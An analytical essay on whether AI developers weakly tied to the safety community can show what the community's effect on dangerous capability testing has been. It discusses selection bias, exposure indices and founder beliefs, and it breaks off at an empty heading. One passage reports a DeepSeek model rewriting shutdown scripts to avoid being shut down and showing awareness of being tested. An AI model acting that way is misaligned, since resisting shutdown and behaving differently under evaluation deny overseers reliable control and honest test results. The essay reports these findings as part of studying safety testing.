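# Can AI developers with weak ties to the safety community serve as a natural experiment?

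## The comparison and the inference it is meant to support

The AI safety community is a loose network of researchers, nonprofits, funders and independent evaluators who work on catastrophic risk from advanced AI. Some AI developers have many links to it. They hire its researchers, take its funders' money, appoint its members as advisers or pay its evaluators to test their models. Others have few such links. A tie is a link of this kind with a known date. A developer with many ties is strongly tied, and one with few is weakly tied. The difference is a matter of degree, and measuring it is a separate problem.

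Over the past few years AI developers have begun to test whether their models could help someone make a biological weapon, attack computer networks or act outside human control. People in the safety community had pressed for such tests, but developers might have run them anyway. We can't observe what developers would have done without the community, so one could use those with weak ties to it as a stand-in and infer that every developer would have handled dangerous capabilities as they do. Whether that inference holds depends on how developers came to have their ties.

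### Dangerous capability evaluations

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether a model could help cause severe harm. Testers may ask the model questions about laboratory work and compare its answers with those of experts, or run an uplift trial, which measures how much access to the model helps novices with a task. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, gives the example of Anthropic's tests on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which combined uplift trials, attempts to automate the work of acquiring a pathogen, and a public biology benchmark. A model may be able to fulfil a request it refuses, so careful testers also try to draw out everything it can do.

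Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) is a recent example. The Chinese developer DeepSeek commissioned it, and Concordia, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, designed and ran the tests. They covered cyber offence, biological risks, chemical risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, with and without added guardrails, and compared the model with its predecessor and three competitors. The model could help a user find and exploit software vulnerabilities but could not carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. It rewrote shutdown scripts to avoid being shut down in 40 percent of the relevant cases without guardrails and 12 percent with them. Concordia warns that the model often showed awareness of being tested on benchmarks of this type, so these percentages should be interpreted cautiously.

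The outcome compared across developers is the thoroughness of their testing, meaning how complete and demanding it is. Breadth of coverage, effort to draw out capabilities and the tester's independence all affect thoroughness. It is much harder to observe than whether a company has a policy.

### Safety frameworks and the Seoul commitments

The policy in question is a safety framework, a developer's published account of how it tests for severe risks and what it will do when a model reaches a threshold. METR, then called ARC Evals, introduced the idea in 2023 under the name "responsible scaling policy". METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) lists five components: the capabilities that would make further scaling unsafe, the protections that current models need, the procedures for spotting warning signs, the response if capabilities outrun protections (a pause, if necessary), and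 a way for outsiders to check that the developer complies. For example, before building a model that could walk a would-be terrorist through a biology protocol, a developer would need security good enough to prevent theft of the model's weights (its trained parameters). Before deploying the model, it would also need monitoring and usage restrictions. The scheme depends on evaluation, because without it nobody knows whether a model has reached a threshold. When Anthropic announced its own policy, it credited ARC Evals with originating the approach that inspired it.

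The idea reached a wider group of companies in May 2024, when the British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists the sixteen original signatories: nine American companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, IBM and Inflection AI), two South Korean ones (Samsung Electronics and Naver), two organisations from the United Arab Emirates (G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute), Cohere of Canada, Mistral AI of France and Zhipu.ai of China (now Z.ai). 01.AI, Magic, MiniMax and NVIDIA joined later.

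AGORA has archived the full text as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Signatories agreed to assess the risks of their frontier models across the life cycle, including before deployment, to set thresholds at which severe risk would be intolerable, and to monitor how close a model comes to them. They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model at all if mitigations cannot keep risk below a threshold. They promised internal and external red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke dangerous behaviour) and an explanation of how, if at all, outsiders take part in their risk assessments. They were to publish a framework by the next summit, in France in early 2025. The promises are voluntary and cover only models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, so a company some way behind the leaders could argue that little of this applies to it yet.

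Having a framework is also only limited evidence of how a developer tests its models. METR compared twelve frameworks in December 2025. Nine contained capability thresholds, and only seven included a stated intention to draw out a model's full capabilities during evaluation. The threats in Cohere's framework include malware, child sexual exploitation and discriminatory outputs, which are quite different from pandemics and loss of control. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave twelve frameworks a median score of roughly 18 percent.

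The table below compares sixteen developers. "Hosted" means users can reach a developer's strongest models only through servers that the developer or a partner runs. "Open weights" means anyone can download, run and modify the trained parameters. "Mixed" means the developer has done both.

| Developer | Signed Seoul commitments | Framework published | Usual release mode | Home jurisdiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
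| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Hosted | United States |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Hosted | United States |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | Hosted | United States / United Kingdom |
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | Hosted | United States |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | Hosted | United States |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | Mixed | United States |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Mixed | United States |
| NVIDIA | Yes (joined later) | Yes | Open weights | United States |
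| IBM | Yes | No (summary of existing practices) | Open weights | United States |
| Cohere | Yes | Yes | Mixed | Canada |
| Naver | Yes | Yes | Mixed | South Korea |
| G42 | Yes | Yes | Open weights | United Arab Emirates |
| Mistral | Yes | No | Open weights | France |
| Z.ai | Yes | No | Open weights | China |
| Alibaba | No | No | Mixed | China |
| DeepSeek | No | Yes (December 2026) | Open weights | China |

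The "no" entries in the framework column are the most likely to go out of date. Those for Mistral, Z.ai and Alibaba rest on the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which the nonprofit rates nine developers on evidence up to 3 June 2026. IBM's rests on an undated list, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. DeepSeek also had no framework in the June evidence, but on 3 December it published a risk policy, which Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026) describes. The company now sorts its unreleased models into three tiers by comparing them with the strongest open-weight and frontier models in each of four risk areas. An ethics committee must approve any release of weights from the upper two tiers.

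So Mistral signed but, on the June evidence, has no framework, while a company that never signed has one. Mistral's lack of a framework doesn't mean it does no testing, since in October 2026 it announced that it was red-teaming Large 4 with cybersecurity firms, vetted partners and state authorities before releasing the weights.

The columns are also correlated. All five hosted developers in the table signed and have a framework, while only three of the six open-weight developers have a framework. Splitting these companies by their ties to the safety community will probably also split them by release mode and country.

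### Two opposite readings of the same developers

People can draw contrary lessons from the weakly tied developers. One is "they test too, so the community was not needed". Written out, it runs:

1. Weakly tied developers test for dangerous capabilities about as thoroughly as strongly tied ones.
2. Without their ties, the strongly tied developers would have tested as the weakly tied ones do. *(Needs ties assigned as if at random.)*
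3. The weakly tied developers' testing owes nothing to the safety community by any other route.
4. Therefore developers would have tested without the community.

The other is "they test less, so the community mattered":

1. Weakly tied developers test less thoroughly than strongly tied ones.
2. Without their ties, the strongly tied developers would have tested as the weakly tied ones do. *(Needs ties assigned as if at random.)*
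3. Therefore the ties produced the difference in testing.
4. Ties are a channel through which the community acts on developers, so the community mattered.

The two arguments start from conflicting factual premises but rely on the same assumption. Better data on who tests what would settle the factual disagreement, but it would not show whether the assumption is true.

DeepSeek can be cited as evidence for both sides. It commissioned an assessment from Concordia across five risk areas and wrote a policy without having signed anything at Seoul, which seems to support the view that weakly tied developers test too. But it published that policy more than three years after METR proposed the idea, and the Future of Life Institute had given DeepSeek a failing grade in the meantime, which seems to support the view that they test less. The case also counts against the claim that the safety community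 has no influence on weakly tied developers. Concordia belongs to that community on any reasonable definition, and paying it for an evaluation is itself a tie. The new policy also refers to red-line categories from a risk framework that Concordia wrote with the Shanghai AI Laboratory, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026).

### Effect and selection bias

The standard way to make the shared assumption precise in statistics is to assign each developer two potential outcomes. Y(1) is how thoroughly the developer would test if it were strongly tied, and Y(0) is how thoroughly it would test at the same time if it were weakly tied. The effect of strong rather than weak ties on that developer's thoroughness is Y(1) − Y(0). Nobody observes both outcomes, because a developer can't be strongly and weakly tied at the same time.

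What one can observe is the average of Y(1) among strongly tied developers and the average of Y(0) among weakly tied ones. Subtract the second from the first, then add and subtract the average Y(0) of the strongly tied group, the score they would have had without their ties. The result is an identity:

observed difference = effect of ties on the strongly tied developers + selection bias

where

effect = average Y(1) of the strongly tied − average Y(0) of the strongly tied

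selection bias = average Y(0) of the strongly tied − average Y(0) of the weakly tied

Selection bias is the gap that would have existed between the two groups even if no developer had strong ties. Some invented scores on a scale from 0 to 100 show how much it can matter:

| Group average | With strong ties | With weak ties |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly tied developers | 75 (observed) | 55 (unobserved) |
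| Weakly tied developers | 45 (unobserved) | 30 (observed) |

An outsider sees only the 75 and the 30, which differ by 45 points. The ties account for 20 of those points (75 − 55). The other 25 (55 − 30) come from differences between companies that form ties and companies that don't, so someone who credited the safety community with the whole gap would estimate its effect at more than twice its actual size.

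The comparison can also understate the effect of ties. Suppose the strongly tied developers score 60 but would have scored 40 without ties, while the weakly tied developers score 60 unaided, perhaps because they are large firms with cautious legal departments. The observed difference is then zero, and the argument that "they test too" looks unanswerable, even though ties raised the strongly tied developers' scores by 20 points.

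Random assignment would make the two groups alike, on average, in what they would do without ties. The selection term would then be zero, as the marked premise requires. With only sixteen or twenty developers, though, even random assignment could leave the groups unbalanced by chance.

Even a comparison between developers that is free of selection bias would miss part of the safety community's effect, because Y(0) describes a developer with weak ties in a world that still contains the community, its published frameworks and its evaluators. If the strongly tied developers in the table would have scored only 20 had the community never existed, its total effect on them is 55 points, of which 20 come from direct ties and 35 from its other influences. The comparison would recover only the 20 points from direct ties.

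### Confounders, mediators and natural experiments

Selection bias typically comes from confounders, which here are factors that affect both the strength of a developer's ties to the safety community and the thoroughness of its testing. For example, a founder who fears catastrophe may hire safety researchers and also order strict tests, but would have ordered the tests no matter who the company hired. An analyst who can measure such a factor should compare developers that are similar in that respect.

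Unlike a confounder, a mediator should not be controlled for, because it is a step on the path by which the community affects testing. If an evaluator persuades a company to adopt a safety framework, and the framework requires the company to test, the framework is a mediator. Comparing only companies that have frameworks would discard part of the effect being studied. A variable can be both a confounder and a mediator. Open-weight release might shape a company's dealings with the safety community and its attitude to testing, but an adviser from the community might also have talked the company out of releasing its weights.

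Researchers who cannot assign a treatment at random look for a natural experiment, in which events outside their control assign it as if at random. The classic case is the physician John Snow's study of cholera in London, published in *On the Mode of Communication of Cholera* (1855). Two companies supplied water to much of south London. In 1852 the Lambeth company moved its intake up the Thames, above the city's sewage, while the Southwark and Vauxhall company kept drawing from the polluted stretch. Across a large area both companies' pipes ran down the same streets, so neighbours of similar means, in similar houses, drank different water. Many did not know which company supplied them.

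When cholera returned in 1854, Snow traced which company supplied water to each house where someone had died of it. Over the first seven weeks he counted 1,263 deaths in the 40,046 houses that Southwark and Vauxhall supplied, or 315 per 10,000 houses. For Lambeth he counted 98 deaths in 26,107 houses, or 37 per 10,000. The comparison is persuasive because households did little to sort themselves between the companies by their risk of cholera. A landlord or an earlier tenant had often chosen the company years before Lambeth moved its intake.

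AI developers, by contrast, choose most of their ties. A company hires a safety researcher, accepts a grant or signs an evaluation contract because somebody in charge wants to, and that person may well want thorough testing too. The weakly tied developers could serve as Snow's Lambeth households did only if ties had been formed for reasons unrelated to how much each company already cared about the danger.

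## Measuring how closely a developer is tied to the safety community

An analyst has to count developers' ties to the safety community before asking why some form more than others, and counting them requires deciding who belongs to that community.

### Who belongs to the community

Political scientists call groups of this kind epistemic communities. In the introduction to a journal issue on the subject, Haas (1992) defined an epistemic community as a network of professionals with recognised expertise and an authoritative claim to knowledge that bears on policy. Its members share values, beliefs about what causes the problem they work on, standards for judging evidence, and a policy project. The shared values distinguish it from a profession. In Haas's example, economists are a profession, but Keynesians may be an epistemic community because they work on particular projects that follow from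 their common views. By the same test, an engineer who runs a biology benchmark because a manager asked for it belongs to the machine learning profession but not necessarily to the safety community.

Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, applied a version of this concept to AI. They describe overlapping groups that formed around effective altruism (a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good), longtermism (the view that effects on the far future matter a great deal) and the study of existential risk. The groups sustain themselves through web forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, criticised earlier research for looking almost only at scientists. A study of AI safety that did the same would leave out members who aren't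 scientists, such as funders.

A narrow definition of the community covers only people and organisations, including funders, whose work centres on catastrophic or existential risk from AI. Members needn't be effective altruists. Dan Hendrycks, for example, is a member because he works on this kind of risk. He runs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that in 2023 published a statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. He says he was never an adherent of effective altruism, although VentureBeat's *Doomer advisor joins Musk's xAI* notes that he receives money from Open Philanthropy, a funder with roots in that movement.

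A broad definition of the safety community would cover anyone who works on the safety of frontier models, including developers' own staff, academics, government institutes and commercial security firms. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) discuss an even broader conception, which counts any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI as safety research, though they find that it doesn't match how people in the field talk.

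Identifying members of the safety community by keyword search brings in many people with no connection to the narrow community and misses some who are central to it. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller searched the proceedings of twelve conferences from 2020 to 2025 for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, then had a language model filter the matches. They found 9,634 authors whose matching papers were purely about safety, but only 1,233 of those had more than one such paper. The search also left out preprints and forum posts, and existential-risk researchers built much of their intellectual life outside academia, as Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes.

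The choice of definition can change which developer looks closer to the community. The Future of Life Institute's list of technical safety papers published by nine developers since 2023 includes four from Alibaba and none from xAI, so Alibaba looks closer on the broad definition. But xAI looks closer on the narrow one, because Hendrycks advises it and the institute found no safety mentoring or research grants at Alibaba. The list also includes papers on evaluating dangerous capabilities, so under the broad definition a developer can count as more closely tied because it does the testing that its ties might explain.

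The narrow definition is therefore better for counting ties, with the broad one as a check. Government institutes are hard to classify. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a state body, but one of its founding research directors, David Krueger, also initiated the 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI. It makes sense to run the comparison both with and without such institutes.

### What could count as a tie

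Hiring is probably the best sign of the safety community's influence inside a company, since people who come from a safety organisation bring its beliefs, skills and contacts. Professional profiles and announcements show when people were hired, but no complete register exists, and these sources miss anyone who absorbed the community's views without working for one of its organisations. Mentoring is easier to check. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all provide mentors to MATS, a programme that trains new safety researchers, whom a developer might later hire.

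A measure based on staff moves should also count only moves into a developer. In June 2026 the Center for AI Safety's *CAIS Names Former xAI Leader Devin Kim President* (2026) announced the appointment of Kim, an early xAI engineer who was by then in dispute with the company. According to Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026), he alleges in a lawsuit that xAI dismissed him in September 2025, before a presentation to its leaders about safety. Counting moves in both directions would credit xAI with a new tie to the safety community because, by Kim's account, it had fired an employee who pressed for safety.

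Signatures are the easiest indicator to collect because they are public and dated. More than 500 academics and industry leaders signed the extinction statement, according to Time's *Dan Hendrycks*, and the signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, its president and two other co-founders. But a founder can sign a statement without dealing with the people who wrote it. Signatures are evidence of founders' beliefs, which are a likely confounder, so they are more useful for measuring that confounder than for counting ties.

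Funding can tie a developer to the safety community in either direction. A funder who holds a stake in a developer has some claim on its attention, whereas a developer that pays outside researchers shows interest in their work but gives them no power over its own. Large grants are often public, but the terms of private investments often aren't. Counting only grants from the community's traditional donors would also miss newer sources of money. *A genealogy of AI safety* reports that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023 and that about $268 million of venture capital has gone into safety startups.

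Advisers may have direct access to a company's leaders, but their title is little evidence of how often anyone consults them. Dan Hendrycks became xAI's safety adviser in July 2023. He receives a symbolic salary of one dollar and no equity, according to SCAI's *Dan Hendrycks* (2025), a profile on a Singapore government site. *Elon Musk's xAI safety whisperer just became an advisor to Scale AI* (Goldman, 2024) reports, based on his LinkedIn profile, that he also became an adviser to Scale AI, a data-labelling company, in November 2024. When one person creates ties at several companies, an analyst shouldn't treat those ties as independent. The end date of an adviser's role is also often missing, because departures tend to attract less notice than appointments.

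Work with outside evaluators gives people from the community direct access to a model, sometimes before release. The Future of Life Institute collected the names of these evaluators for one recent model per developer, along with details of mentoring and grants:

| Developer | MATS mentors | Support for outside safety research | Outside testers of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Model credits, fellowships | UK AISI |
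| OpenAI | Yes | $7.5 million to a UK AISI fund, model credits | Apollo Research, SecureBio, Irregular, US CAISI, UK AISI |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Fund of $5–15 million a year | Apollo Research, Dreadnode, Vaultis |
| Meta | None found | None found | Apollo Research, SecureBio, Irregular, Scale AI, Handshake AI, Deloitte, Faculty AI, Frontier Design |
| xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba, Mistral | None found | None found | None found |

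Measured by number of testers, Meta is the most closely tied developer, and Anthropic is the least closely tied of the top four. Counting only Apollo Research and SecureBio, which concentrate on catastrophic risks, still leaves Meta with two and Anthropic with none. Since Anthropic modelled its safety policy on a proposal from METR, this more likely reflects the weakness of judging each developer by one model than a real difference. Financial ties are also a poor measure. METR has assessed OpenAI's models, but OpenAI reports no financial ties with it, so a search for paid contracts would miss that link. The indicators don't separate the five developers in the last row, although one of them has had an adviser from the safety community since 2023.

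Forum membership can mean taking part in LessWrong, a web forum central to the safety community, or belonging to the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies. LessWrong posts are public and dated, such as the one from December 2025 in which Google DeepMind's interpretability team explained its change of research strategy, but they may reflect the interests of a few employees more than company policy. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have signed the Frontier Model Forum's agreement to share information about threats and dangerous capabilities, and the Forum helped to fund a randomised trial of whether models help novices with laboratory work. Membership of the Forum may well affect testing, but it mainly connects developers with one another, so it belongs with the study of diffusion.

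Many contacts between developers and the safety community leave no public record. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) summarizes a finding by Ahmed and colleagues that the community relies heavily on trust and reputation, and people who trust each other seldom publicize their conversations. A developer can also use the community's work without having a tie to it. METR publishes sample safety frameworks and invites developers to get in touch, but a company could copy a sample without contacting METR.

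### An exposure index and its weights

The obvious way to combine the indicators is an exposure index, a weighted sum of dated ties:

E(t) = w₁n₁(t) + w₂n₂(t) + … + wₖnₖ(t)

Here nⱼ(t) is the number of ties of kind j that a developer had formed by date t, and wⱼ is the weight the analyst gives to that kind. The arithmetic is trivial, but the weights are not. Take two invented developers:

| Developer | Hires from the community | Advisers | Evaluation contracts | Index with weights 1, 1, 1 | Index with weights 1, 5, 3 |
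|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 0 | 1 | 9 | 11 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 16 |

With equal weights, A is more closely tied to the safety community. The other weighting counts advisers and evaluators more heavily than hires and puts B well ahead, on the reasoning that an adviser may talk to the chief executive and an evaluator works directly on the model, while a new hire may spend a year on something unrelated. Both weightings are reasonable. If a hire is worth one point, A leads only when the weight of an adviser plus twice the weight of a contract is less than six, and analysts currently have no evidence that would settle whether it is. They could also divide by headcount, which would favour small companies.

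An analyst should therefore fix the weights before looking at any developer's testing, and put most trust in orderings that hold under any positive weights. One developer ranks above another under any positive weights if it has at least as many ties of every kind and more of at least one kind. On the public data, OpenAI ranks above Mistral in this way. The order among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind is not settled, but this matters less if the aim is only to sort developers into strongly and weakly tied.

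### Errors, dates and circularity

Any such index will contain errors, because some ties never become public and others exist only on paper. If the errors are random, meaning unrelated both to a developer's true ties and to its testing, they make the effect of ties look smaller than it is. Some developers with high scores will have them by mistake. Their testing reflects their true, more ordinary ties, so testing differs less between high and low scorers than it would if the scores were accurate. For a simple regression on a large sample,

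estimated effect ≈ true effect × variance of true ties / (variance of true ties + variance of errors)

Suppose each point of true exposure raises thoroughness by 3 points, and the measurement errors have half the variance of true exposure. The regression will then estimate an effect of 2 points (3 × 1/1.5).

The measurement errors here are probably not all random, so the real effect could be smaller than the estimate. A company that publishes a lot reveals both its ties to the safety community and its safety tests, while a secretive one looks isolated and careless whether or not it is. Only five of the nine developers answered the Future of Life Institute's survey, including all four with entries in the table above. The institute says it has trouble telling poor transparency from poor practice. Errors of this sort push the estimate up, while random errors pull it toward zero, and nobody knows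 which effect is larger.

Ties must also come before the testing they might explain. A company that has already decided to test for biological risks will look for an evaluator, so the decision creates the tie. When DeepSeek commissioned Concordia's assessment, the tie and the test were part of the same event. To explain why a developer has a framework, an analyst should count only ties formed before the framework appeared, preferably at least a year before, since drafting takes time. Reverse causation is still possible, because a developer may hire safety researchers as the first step in a plan to test.

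Publishing a framework must not count as a tie, because publication is one of the outcomes under study. If four developers have two ties each and only two publish frameworks, ties can't explain the difference. Adding a point for having a framework would change the scores to 3, 3, 2 and 2, and ties would then appear to predict publication perfectly. Signing the Seoul commitments raises the same problem, because signatories promised to publish a framework. Evaluation contracts also raise it if the measure of thoroughness includes external testing. In that case, the analyst has to drop the contracts from the index or count only internal tests when measuring thoroughness.

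The outcome measure can also include ties to the safety community. The evidence behind the Future of Life Institute's grades includes mentoring, research grants and access for outside testers. A correlation between an exposure index and those grades would arise partly because both count the same ties.

### Three hard cases: xAI, G42 and Google DeepMind

xAI has one conspicuous tie and little else. Hendrycks had been its adviser for nineteen months when it published a draft framework in February 2025, so that tie passes the test of dates. Inside the company the picture is different. Jimmy Ba, the cofounder who led research and safety, left in February 2026, as Fortune's *Half of xAI founding team has left Elon Musk's AI company* (2026) reported. The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns* quotes a former employee as saying "There is zero safety whatsoever in the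 company." Former employees may have grievances, but the Future of Life Institute also found no evidence of a meaningful safety team. With equal weights Hendrycks's role adds one point to xAI's score; with the access weights it adds five, as much as five hires. Weakly tied seems the right label for xAI, provided nobody reads it as untied. Its framework can't show what a developer does when it has no contact with the community.

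G42 is little known in the safety community, and a search for hires, advisers and forum posts would probably give it a score near zero. Yet SaferAI, a nonprofit that specialises in AI risk management, helped to write its framework, and one such tie could affect a framework's content more than a dozen hires elsewhere in the company. Under the rule about dates, this help doesn't count as exposure when the outcome is the framework, because the two happened at the same time, but it does count when the outcome is G42's later testing. The best solution is to classify G42 as weakly tied before its framework and to record SaferAI's help separately, so that nobody mistakes the framework for one written without the safety community. SaferAI's researchers also wrote *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which scores G42's framework, so an analyst who used those scores would be relying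 on an organisation that helped to write one of the frameworks being scored.

It is hard to decide whether to treat Google or Google DeepMind as the developer. Google signed the Seoul commitments and the Frontier Model Forum's agreement, but the safety framework, the MATS mentors, the research fund and the posts on LessWrong belong to Google DeepMind, which is part of Google. These ties would look negligible if measured per employee across all of Google. The natural unit is the organisation that builds and tests the models, which makes Google DeepMind strongly tied. Google may still make the final decision on a release, since the Future of Life Institute could not establish which internal body can halt a deployment independently of executive leadership. Ties that Google formed for the whole company should therefore go in Google DeepMind's row. Giving Google its own row would count one developer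 twice in a sample of only about sixteen.

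## Founder beliefs and the choice to form ties

Founders who worry about AI risk may both seek out the safety community and order thorough tests, which is the most obvious source of selection bias in the comparison. Developers' plans and the community's choices can also make ties and testing correlate even if the ties have no effect.

### Selection by plans and by the community

A developer that already plans to run tests may hire a safety researcher to carry them out, so a hire that comes before the tests did not necessarily cause them. If the job advertisement already described the tests, that would reveal this reverse causation. The researcher may still have improved the tests. Without the researcher, the company might have run a multiple-choice benchmark instead of a trial with novices.

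The safety community also chooses which developers to work with. Evaluators and nonprofits have few staff, so they have reason to approach companies that are likely to say yes. Suppose five developers each have an 80 percent chance of adopting some test on their own, and another five each have a 20 percent chance. If an evaluator works with the first five and raises each one's chance by 10 points, then on average 90 percent of its partners will adopt the test, compared with 20 percent of the others. The evaluator caused only 10 points of that 70-point gap.

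If it had worked with the reluctant five instead, 30 percent of its partners would have adopted the test, compared with 80 percent of the other developers, and its help would have looked harmful. Some groups have reason to approach the most reluctant developers, because a careless developer may be the most dangerous one. Targeting can therefore bias the comparison in either direction, so an analyst needs to know how the groups chose which developers to approach and which ones turned them down.

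### Why network data can't separate similarity from influence

Shalizi and Thomas (2010) showed how general the problem is in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*. Homophily is the tendency of similar people to form ties, and contagion is influence that passes along those ties. In their example, Ian's parents ask whether he would jump off a bridge if his friend Joey did. Ian might say yes because Joey's example would inspire him. Or both might have a taste for thrills, which led them to become friends through a love of roller coasters and also makes them likely to jump. Restraining Joey would help keep Ian off the bridge only if Joey influences him. Someone who sees only friendships and jumps can't tell which explanation is right.

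If a developer takes Ian's place and a safety organisation takes Joey's, the causal diagram has five arrows:

- developer's concern → tie
- organisation's concern → tie
- developer's concern → developer's testing
- organisation's concern → organisation's earlier work on testing
- organisation's earlier work on testing → developer's testing (influence, possible only where there is a tie)

The dispute is about the last arrow, which represents the organisation's influence on the developer's testing. Even without that influence, the organisation's work would predict the testing. The work is a sign of the organisation's concern, a developer with ties to the organisation probably shares that concern, and concerned developers test. If nobody can observe concern directly, the data can be the same whether or not the organisation influences the developer.

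Controlling for the developer's past testing doesn't remove the problem, and neither does assuming that every relationship is linear. Even influence that seems to run only from the community to developers may not be real. Shalizi and Thomas simulated networks of 400 people in which nobody influenced anybody and a hidden trait drove every outcome. Regressions still found apparent influence, and it tended to be stronger in one direction. The difference between the two directions of a one-way friendship was positive in about 77 percent of 5,000 runs, where a sound test would have given about 50 percent.

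One remedy is to measure either everything about concern that affects testing or everything about it that affects ties. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) suggests that this will rarely be possible, because the social network data researchers usually have are very unlikely to include enough of the traits that lead people to form ties. The paper also identifies a second confounder that is nearly always present, the environment that linked people share. Developers who recruit in the same city, for example, share an environment.

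Another remedy is to compare against a contact who is just as similar but could not have had any influence. Shalizi and Thomas take this idea from earlier work by Elwert and Christakis. Any apparent influence from that contact must be due to homophily, and if other contacts appear to have more influence, the excess is presumably real. For AI developers, the comparison could be ties to groups that study the internal workings of models and give no advice on dangerous capability evaluations. If those ties predicted thorough testing as well as ties to evaluators do, selection would be the more likely explanation for both. This works only if concerned founders are equally drawn to both kinds of group, which would be hard to establish.

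### Do founders' beliefs affect what companies do?

Founders' beliefs can be a confounder only if they affect testing as well as ties. Research on organisations gives some reason to expect that they do. *Imprinting* (Marquis and Tilcsik, 2013) describes how an organisation takes on features of its surroundings during a short sensitive period, such as its founding, and keeps them after the surroundings change. On this account, a company set up by worried founders would keep testing out of habit and structure, even if the founders left or became less worried.

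Hambrick and Mason argued in 1984 that top managers' values and experience affect a company's choices by shaping what the managers notice in a complicated situation and how they interpret it. *Upper Echelons Theory*, a review from Newcastle University, adds two qualifications from later research. Managers' characteristics matter more where managers have more discretion. For example, chief executives' characteristics had a stronger effect on company performance in the United States than in Japan. The characteristics of the whole top team also usually predict a company's choices better than those of the chief executive alone.

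If imprinting dominates, testing should stay much the same when leaders change, but if current executives matter more, testing should change too. Either way, an analyst who looks only at a chief executive's current statements will measure belief poorly.

### What the leaders of five developers have said

The Future of Life Institute has collected many public statements by leaders of AI developers. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, puts the chance of a catastrophic outcome at about 25 percent. In 2023 he warned the US Congress that AI could make it possible to create biological weapons within two or three years. Elon Musk, who founded xAI, called AI humanity's "biggest existential threat" in 2014. In 2024 he estimated a 10 to 20 percent chance that it "goes bad", and in 2026 he told the jury in his case against OpenAI's Sam Altman that it "could kill us all".

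Meta's leaders have disagreed about AI risk. In 2024 Mark Zuckerberg said it made sense to worry about biological weapons, but described deception by AI as a longer-term, theoretical risk and worried more about an untrustworthy government or company gaining control of very strong AI. Alexandr Wang, who became Meta's chief AI officer in 2025, had warned before he joined that rogue actors could use superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) to engineer biological weapons. After that year's change of leadership, Meta put more emphasis on catastrophic risk and widened the range of risks in its safety framework. This fits the theory about executives better than it fits imprinting, although legal deadlines in Europe and the United States were also approaching.

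Arthur Mensch, who runs Mistral, calls warnings about extreme risk "distraction tactics" that large companies use to obtain rules that shut out smaller rivals. He sees little scientific evidence for existential risk, or for the claim that language models can generate biological weapons. But he thinks AI's influence on how people think and vote is its biggest near-term risk. Mistral also told Axios, in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, that it is itself a risk for a handful of companies to decide behind closed doors what is safe for everyone else. A single scale from unworried to worried would therefore misdescribe the company, because its leaders worry about other risks, most of which dangerous capability evaluations don't measure.

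The beliefs of Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, are the hardest to determine because he rarely speaks in public, and Beijing reportedly told the company not to talk to the media without approval. According to ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, the company's mission statement doesn't mention safety or the stakes for humanity. An unconfirmed transcript of a meeting with investors circulated in 2026. The Standard's *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit* reports that Liang put the long-term development of artificial general intelligence, or AGI, ahead of maximising profit. In the excerpts in Momentum Works' *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's fundraising meeting* (2026), he describes using AI to speed up AI research, and catastrophic risk does not come up. But he was answering investors' questions about technology and money, so his silence is weak evidence that he has no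 such worries, and it would be a mistake to record him as unconcerned in a dataset.

### Testing the belief explanation on xAI

A founder's fear of catastrophe does not reliably lead to thorough testing, or xAI would be among the most thorough developers. It fell from fourth to seventh place in the Future of Life Institute's 2026 index and received a failing grade. The research on executives makes this harder to dismiss, because Musk has unusually wide discretion at xAI.

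One possible explanation is that he fears AI but doesn't see these tests as the answer. When he launched the company in 2023, he argued that a maximally curious AI would want to keep humanity around because people are interesting. Someone who believes that will work on making models curious and may see less need to measure how much they could help a terrorist. The belief that matters for testing is that AI could cause a catastrophe and that evaluations would help prevent one. Founders talk much more about the first part than the second, which is much closer to what the safety community teaches.

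He may also think that letting careless rivals win would be worse than testing too little. Or his public warnings may be a poor guide to how he runs the company. The Future of Life Institute concluded that what Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI say in public differs from what they do.

Z.ai also fits the belief explanation poorly. In October 2025, its chief executive, Peng Zhang, signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. The company still had no safety framework when the institute graded it the following summer.

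These two companies show that a worried leader is not enough to produce thorough testing. Worry may still have an effect, since xAI might have tested even less under a founder who shared Mensch's views. xAI counts equally against the view that ties are enough, because it has had an adviser from the safety community since its first month in public.

### How much of a gap could belief explain?

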